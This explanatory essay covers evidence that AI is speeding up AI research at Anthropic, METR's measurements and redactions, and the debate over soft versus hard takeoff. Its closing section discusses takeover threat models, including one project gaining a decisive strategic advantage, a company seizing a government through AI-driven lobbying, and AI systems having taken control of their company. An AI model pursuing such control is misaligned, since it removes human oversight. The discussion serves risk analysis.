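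Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have had a slow spell before October 2025. If a company that normally gains 10 points a year gained only 7 one year and 14 the next, its pace would seem to have doubled but would be only 1.4 times normal.

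Scores for the newer, unreleased models kept climbing at the faster rate, which strengthens the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that from the public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

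METR judges overall that progress was about twice as fast, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. On the simplest reading, the 80% estimate means that progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

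The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The loop METR observed still includes people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

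### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that finding.

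Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but it would let other researchers argue about which was right. For now, they can debate the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below double and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have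 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Even with full access, METR could say little about work that is hard to score. Its estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum. A model that already scores 97% on a test can gain at most three more points, however much it improves.

### Code and delegated work

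Companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. Chan and colleagues collected two from Anthropic. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose researchers used to spend a third of their time writing code. If AI took over 80% of that coding and they needed no time to check it, they would work about 1.36 times as fast. The 26% would imply a similar gain, about 1.35 times, if AI had taken over a typical quarter of the work, but it may have taken the easiest quarter or done jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. Researchers who finish their programming sooner may also still have to wait weeks for a training run.

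Another possible measure is the volume of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

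People's reports of how much AI helps them also depend on the question. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had made them three times as fast, but by the median estimates their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Some of the extra speed presumably goes into less important work.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. But it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

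### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to finish various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

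Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is strong evidence that progress is fast, but weaker evidence that it is accelerating. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, with a lower bound of 107 days. The newer estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that range. The task set has also changed, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

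The pace of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that turned horizons of 10 and 20 hours into 23 and 46 would still leave one doubling between them. The trend would be wrong, however, if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because they would finish sooner than typical experts and make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

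Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment's team found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but good results on checkable tasks are a poor guide to how quickly they are improving on these.

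Companies' records of real work give much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For matched models, the horizon he inferred from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

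The twelve-minute figure and another of OpenAI's results can both be right, though twelve minutes sounds very low in comparison. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent might finish nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still fail more than a fifth of the fifteen-minute ones, because short tasks can fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request or a missing file.

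Naam considers the objection that some delegated tasks may also be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them, an agent would need to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. This makes his comparison less damning than a ratio of 33 suggests, but a 27-hour horizon still doesn't mean that a company can delegate any three-day project and expect the agent to finish it.

### Does a doubled pace keep doubling?

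Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks its findings are the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates from the doubled pace how much AI is helping researchers.

Cotra first separates software from training compute, since both make models more capable. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, triple its earlier rate. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she uses a range of two to three times.

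Research takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so tripling software progress on the same compute takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Her range becomes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times.

In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra takes this as support for her estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Her result also depends heavily on her assumption about compute. If labour accounted for 70% of research output instead of half, tripling software progress would take only 4.8 times the labour.

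If AI already multiplies researchers' labour by ten, the next models may arrive sooner and multiply it further. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds like this, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

A doubled pace can lead to such a short forecast if progress keeps raising the pace. In the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in two. If each such round of progress doubles the pace again, the next round takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the total stays below a year however many rounds follow. If each round raised the pace by 50% instead, the limit would be two years, and at 10% it would be ten years. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how much each round adds to the pace, which METR's published figures don't include.

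A single year of data can't even show that the pace will go on rising. These three patterns, measured in old years of progress, begin identically:

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| The pace doubles once and stays there | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| The pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Anthropic's unreleased models are evidence against the first pattern, but the published data can't yet distinguish between the other two. Data from the next six months could help. If the pace immediately doubled again, as in the one-year forecast, those months would bring two years of progress at the old pace, compared with one if the current pace held. But METR's estimates for the past year range from 1.1 to 2.9, so measurements over half a year might be too imprecise to show the difference.

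Sceptics reply that AI can speed up research once without setting off a self-sustaining process. Naam's estimate that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong looks too pessimistic if METR is right about the cause of the doubling. But by Cotra's own argument, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace, because ideas become harder to find, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate.

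Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration could be temporary because companies are scaling up compute-intensive methods from a very low base. A company that uses 1% of its training compute on a method can increase that tenfold and still have 90% left. Once the method takes half of the compute, its share can at most double, so gains from this source must slow down.

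Popst also argues that the Epoch index sped up at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. That shows a speed-up can happen without AI doing the research, but it doesn't explain the later speed-up that METR measured. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer Popst either, since a company can shift compute between methods without the total growing any faster. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each area of training and may have taken such shifts into account, but the public can't check whether it did.

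Forecasters who expected little acceleration seem to have underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Todd's forecast extends the trend in the share of tasks delegated to AI, which does not measure speed.

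### Which data produced the gains?

New public text can hardly explain why progress doubled in a year, because the supply grows slowly and the largest models have little left to gain from it. Anthropic may have found ways for its models to learn more from text it already had, but that would be an improvement in method.

Training on checked attempts is a more likely source. Models have improved most in coding and mathematics, and Chan and colleagues write that recent progress in those subjects has relied on this training. But benchmarks also measure progress best in those subjects, so the pattern may partly reflect better measurement.

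The loop needs much less help from people if AI can build good tasks for training its successors this way. METR's experiment with AI-designed evaluations is relevant because an evaluation, like a training environment, needs a worthwhile task and a reliable way to score it. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, which suggests that people still do an important part of this work. However, a task can be good enough for training but not for testing the best models.

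Public data may also contribute in ways that token counts don't capture. For example, a developer can remove a feature from an old public software project and ask a model to restore it so that the project's own tests pass. The project is public, but AI may have set up the exercise and an expert may have checked it, so counting such tasks by origin would not show how much each source contributed. To measure that, a company would have to train similar models with and without each kind of data and compare the results.

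METR had access to Anthropic's measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its public assessment does not give separate figures for each stage of training, so readers cannot tell how much of the doubled pace came from AI-built environments, expert-made data or better use of public text. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much data, compute and long training runs limit their progress.

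## What soft takeoff scenarios assume

A company whose research has doubled in pace, as METR found at Anthropic, could still take years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. People expect a soft takeoff for different reasons. Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, but only after weaker AI has visibly changed the world. Hanson doubts that one project could outrun all the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades because institutions adopt new technology slowly. These scenarios draw on six assumptions, any of which could be wrong while the others hold.

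### Weaker systems change the world first

A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, concluded that somebody will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. He also expected the weaker system to bring almost as much economic growth and military power. The strongest systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

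Under Christiano's proposed test, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that people rarely say exactly what would count as a takeoff, a problem this test avoids.

A takeoff can count as slow and still be very quick, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose AI can do any work that people can, human output stays near 100 units a year, and AI output triples every year, from about 1 unit to 4, 11, 33, 100 and 300. Total output first doubles within a single year in the last of these steps, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rises from about 101 to 200, which is a full doubling if human output grows a little. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling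 came first, even though AI output went from a hundredth of human output to three times as much in five years. If AI output had quadrupled every year, the one-year doubling would have come first.

Yudkowsky objected that a weaker version can exist without having much effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange about the essay, he gives the example of the first nuclear reactor. An hour before the reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but useless as a source of power. The reaction dies away if each splitting atom sets off 0.99 others on average, but grows about 20,000-fold in 1,000 rounds if each sets off 1.01. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whose brains share most of the design of human brains but who have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

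Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He expects the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily because developers deliberately make each system more useful than the last, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Yudkowsky answered that evolution needed only a modest number of new genes to turn a chimpanzee-like ancestor into a creature that could master metallurgy and nuclear physics. If a small change in design can add so much general ability, AI developers might find such a change too.

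Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if testing and approval take up nearly all the development time. He predicted that world output would stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around these obstacles, and that everyone would then die almost immediately.

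The history of language models supports the first half of Christiano's argument, since weaker versions came first and people paid to use them long before AI could do much research. The second half remains untested because world output has not come close to doubling in four years. Christiano says in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. If AI companies automate their own research while the economy still grows at its usual rate, Yudkowsky's prediction will look better than Christiano's.

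### No large unused resource is left at human level

LessWrong lists large "resource overhangs" among Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff requires developers to use each resource as soon as it helps, so that little is left unused when AI reaches human level. Grace applies this assumption to text in objecting to Bostrom that a fast reader would already have read the internet, and *Superintelligence 6* extends it to hardware.

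The assumption looks sound for public text, at least with present learning methods, but weaker for computing power. Leading companies already keep their chips busy, but the same chips become far more valuable for research once AI is good enough to do it. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's existing hardware could then do the work of 20 million researchers.

That workforce would probably not become useful all at once, because AI will reach human level at some research tasks before others. Davidson, writing for Forethought, guesses that when a company's AI systems first match its human researchers, the two together will supply about ten times as much labour as the people alone. That would roughly triple the pace of software progress. This would be a big change, but a much smaller one than adding 20 million expert researchers.

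The assumption would fail if AI lacked one essential research skill for years and then acquired it quickly. Because all the other skills would already be in place, the whole AI workforce would quickly become useful. The assumption would also fail if a new learning method suddenly let AI learn much more from old text.

### Important skills need feedback in real time

AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero*. Self-driving cars also learn through repeated attempts, but developing them has taken decades. Narayanan and Kapoor use this contrast to argue that AI will learn most real-world work slowly, since developers can't run millions of unsafe trials on public roads.

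Narayanan writes in *AI as Normal Technology* that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. Developers learn how a product fails when people use it, so slow adoption also slows the next round of improvement. He also argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where people are limited mainly by how much they can calculate. Medical research, for instance, is limited by existing knowledge, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for experiments.

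How long feedback takes depends partly on how many trials people allow at once. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A thousand cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would take three years, and a hundred thousand would take eleven days. But few cities would let a company put that many unproven cars on their roads, and a major software change could mean starting again.

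Extra trials don't help when the outcome itself is slow. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects very fast progress but agrees that experiments that have to follow one another will cause delays.

Davidson replies that AI can do most of its learning in simulation, and that developers would need only a few real tasks to check that its learning method works outside simulation. AI systems could also build virtual tasks that closely resemble real work, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. A self-driving car that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need only about 20 hours on the road.

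According to Transformer, sceptics argue that present models don't understand messy real settings well enough to simulate them, and can't gain that understanding without data from those settings. A driving simulator can prepare a self-driving car for flooded junctions only if its designer, human or AI, thought to include them and knew how water affects the brakes.

Davidson's argument is stronger for learning a skill than for proving that an AI can use it safely. A car that had mastered driving in 20 hours would still need to drive 300 million miles to provide good statistical evidence of its safety. People accept new teenage drivers because they know a lot about how human drivers behave, but a new kind of AI would have no such record. The assumption is therefore most secure for work in which mistakes are rare but serious, and least secure for software research, where programs can run and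 evaluate many of the experiments.

### Real-world data is slow to obtain

If people cooperated, Davidson's plan to record 1,000 workers in each occupation for four months would yield 4,000 months, or about 333 years, of experience per occupation.

Whether that is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If a person takes five years to become good at the job and the AI needs the same, 333 years is plenty. If the AI needs 1,000 times as much experience, it needs 5,000 years, which would take 15,000 people four months to record. If it needs 100,000 times as much, which is roughly how much more text models now need than people do, 1.5 million people would have to take part, which is more than many occupations have. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Transformer, expects AI to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples for every skill.

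Recording a thousand people for four months also misses things that one person would learn over a long career. The recordings can't show whether a loan made in the first week was still being repaid two years later, or whether a newly promoted manager turned out well. Companies' old records may contain such outcomes, but seldom the reasoning behind the original decision. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments, told Transformer that raw recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson himself expects slower progress on skills specific to a single position, where an AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

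Companies have good reasons to refuse to share their data for AI training. A firm's private data may give it an edge, and its competitors could end up using an AI trained on that data. Davidson notes that AI vendors currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Employees may resist recording their work if the recordings would allow a machine to replace them, and managers may want to go on running their own business.

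Davidson expects the value of the data to overcome many of these objections. An AI company could pay a firm more than all its expected future profits, perhaps in shares, and still gain by using the data across the economy. He concedes that such sales could fail even when everyone would benefit, and gives an example with three sandwich companies:

| Who sells their data | Total yearly profit | How the companies share it |
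|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $1 each |
| Two companies | $5 | $4 to the company that held out, $1 to the two sellers together |
| All three | $9 | $3 each if they split it equally |

With an equal split, each company would rather hold out for $4 than accept $3. But if one holds out, the two sellers get $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before, so they won't sell. All three keep earning $1 each unless they can make a binding agreement. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

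He puts more weight on giving each firm exclusive use of a system trained on its own data. This protects the firm's advantage but greatly reduces the amount of training data. A firm with 20 people in one role would record less than seven years of combined experience in four months. That might be enough for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but far too little for one that learns like today's models.

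Competition may matter more than the terms of any deal. If one firm in an industry cuts its costs sharply with such a system, its rivals will find it hard to keep refusing access to their data. Davidson's guess that AI would learn most work within a year of a software explosion applies only to competitive industries. Courts, public hospitals and government departments face much less competitive pressure, and some have legal duties to protect their records, so slow access to their data seems a fairly safe assumption.

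### Improvement is spread across many firms

Hanson argues for gradual change in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He says most innovation consists of small gains by people who build and use things, so a system with many interacting parts tends to improve smoothly. The world economy contains all the other systems, so he expects it to improve most smoothly of all.

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, by imagining a company that makes tools for inventing tools. The company keeps its tools secret and uses each one to improve the others, hoping eventually to outdo the rest of the economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to doubt the plan, because everyone else is also improving tools and can buy one another's.

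J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, applied this reasoning to a single AI in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009). He assumed that about 30,000 researchers were improving AI at the pace of Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, or about 60% a year by his figures, so each researcher contributed about 0.002% a year. A human-level AI working alone on improving itself would improve no faster than that. Hall concluded that it should instead get a job as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware, because it would then benefit from the work of all 30,000 researchers.

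The AI might become better at designing chips, but so would Intel, partly by using similar AI systems. Hall therefore thought that buying chips would remain the better choice, and that an AI trying to do everything itself would fall steadily behind the market.

Even so, his upper limit for the whole field allows rapid growth. He imagined the 30,000 researchers handing their jobs and salaries to AI systems. With cheaper hardware and better software, their effective number would more than triple each year, reaching about 5 billion in a decade. If AI output in the whole economy grew that fast, the takeoff would be near the borderline of Christiano's test.

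Some of Hall's supporting evidence is now out of date. He argued that if programming were easy to automate, programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive, and in 2009 they did not. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) had predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, but coding turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. However, AI companies sell their coding agents to anyone who will pay, including competitors, much as Hall's argument about trade would suggest.

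Hall also expected a delay because he thought unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. In 2007 he thought a single human-level AI would occupy one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. A company can now run many copies of any model it trains, so such a community could form almost as soon as the first suitable model existed.

Secrecy could make the assumption false. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* explains that trade ties an AI project to the wider economy only if trading is the fastest way to improve. Anyone can assemble a leading system if developers license their algorithms, but one project may get well ahead if the leading projects keep theirs to themselves. Today's market is a mixture, since the largest companies sell access to their models, the equivalent of Hall's accountant, but keep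 secret many of the training methods a customer would need to make a better one.

The economist's picture allows for large-scale self-improvement. Issawiki describes a scenario by the researcher Eric Drexler in which many specialised AI services improve one another, although no single system improves itself. Growth in such a world could be very fast without any one firm taking off alone.

### Returns diminish enough to offset automated labour

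A feedback loop that improves only software will slow down if each advance raises the difficulty of finding the next one by more than it increases the supply of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares these two effects and points out that very rapid progress doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Smooth improvement in AI is therefore not evidence that returns to research diminish quickly.

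Hall expected diminishing returns. Most technologies follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then leveling off, and further progress takes a new approach that people have to search for. The part that improves least also limits the overall gain. If processors become ten times as fast but memory only twice as fast, a program that spends half its time waiting for each runs only about 3.3 times as fast.

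Davidson thinks an explosion is likely, but he describes one way this assumption could be correct. Some improvements depend on scale, and if progress would be half as fast without more compute for that reason, r would also be halved. The central estimate for language models would then fall from 1.89 to about 0.95, just below the level needed for acceleration. He says this could "very plausibly" block an explosion, though he counts it as a shortage of compute rather than data.

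Diminishing returns alone would not guarantee a soft takeoff, because the first large addition of AI labour could still bring years of progress within months. Someone who expects a soft takeoff because of diminishing returns also has to assume that automation arrives gradually or that extra researchers are of limited use.

### AI's abilities and its effects on the economy

The six assumptions do not all concern the same thing. Some are about what AI can do, and others are about what happens when people try to use it:

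| Assumption | Mainly concerns | What could happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems change the world first | The economy | AI improves for years with little effect on output, which then changes abruptly |
| No large unused resource is left | Abilities | AI improves sharply when it gains access to the resource or learns to use it |
| Important skills need real-time feedback | Both | AI masters practical work in simulation, and approval becomes the main delay |
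| Real-world data is slow to obtain | Both | AI learns most jobs within months of becoming an efficient learner |
| Improvement is spread across firms | Both | One developer gets far ahead and decides who benefits |
| Returns diminish enough | Abilities | AI research accelerates inside data centres, even if other work changes slowly |

AI's abilities could therefore increase abruptly while the economy changes gradually. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the report, gives his forecast as about three years. His measure counts what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI could do every office job but the law required a person to sign each document, takeoff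 would be complete by Davidson's measure but might not have begun by Christiano's.

Narayanan's slides give several examples of use lagging behind ability. In the first years of generative AI, about 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little for factories until their owners reorganised them around it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and Narayanan says nobody has identified an ability that explains why radiologists are still needed.

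These examples are good evidence about the economy but much weaker evidence about how fast AI's abilities could rise inside a laboratory. An AI company can adopt its own research tools the day they work, without persuading a hospital to use them or rebuilding a factory.

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that treating AI as a normal technology is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", although he is not very worried about recursive self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), he and Kapoor criticised people who adopted the normal-technology view because GPT-5 had disappointed them, saying that one product should not change anyone's forecast so much. The same would apply to one impressive release. But a sudden takeoff would be the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan makes an exception for, so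 slow adoption in the past can't rule it out.

### Why a soft takeoff may be neither slow nor safe

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual change to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but not safe to ski down. Each intermediate stage of a gradual takeoff gives people something to respond to, but they may not have enough time, and a better-prepared rival may use the time more effectively.

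Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might become able to take over the world even in a gradual takeoff. He noted that during and after the Industrial Revolution, military technology changed so quickly that a 30-year lead could be decisive. Ironclad steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of 3 years to about 4 months would matter as much as a 30-year lead did then.

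Leads of that length are common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought a project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries. It would use everything its rivals published, while they could not use its work. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but he did not expect them to become 10 or 100 times as effective. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He estimated a more than 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in this kind of takeoff.

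In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a serious mistake in his argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world makes 100 important discoveries a year, so that a project three years ahead has 300 that nobody else knows. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the others can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need 3,000 discoveries that nobody else knows. That is almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead at the old pace.

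The correction makes a decisive lead much less likely when research is widely spread, but it lowers the odds less when one company does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. In the example, a company that made 30% of the world's 1,000 discoveries a year and kept them all secret would need nine years to go from 300 secret discoveries to 3,000. If the world made 10,000 discoveries a year, the company would need about 11 months. The real times would be longer because rivals would make some of the same discoveries independently, but the example shows why concentration matters more as research speeds up.

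Kokotajlo has since changed his forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. Transformer reports that he moved them back by a few years and later brought them forward by 11 months. A later start gives people more time to prepare, but it does not lengthen the takeoff or spread the research among more companies.

Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead of others to win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of a government without fighting it, by using advanced AI for lobbying and political campaigns. He usually imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company.
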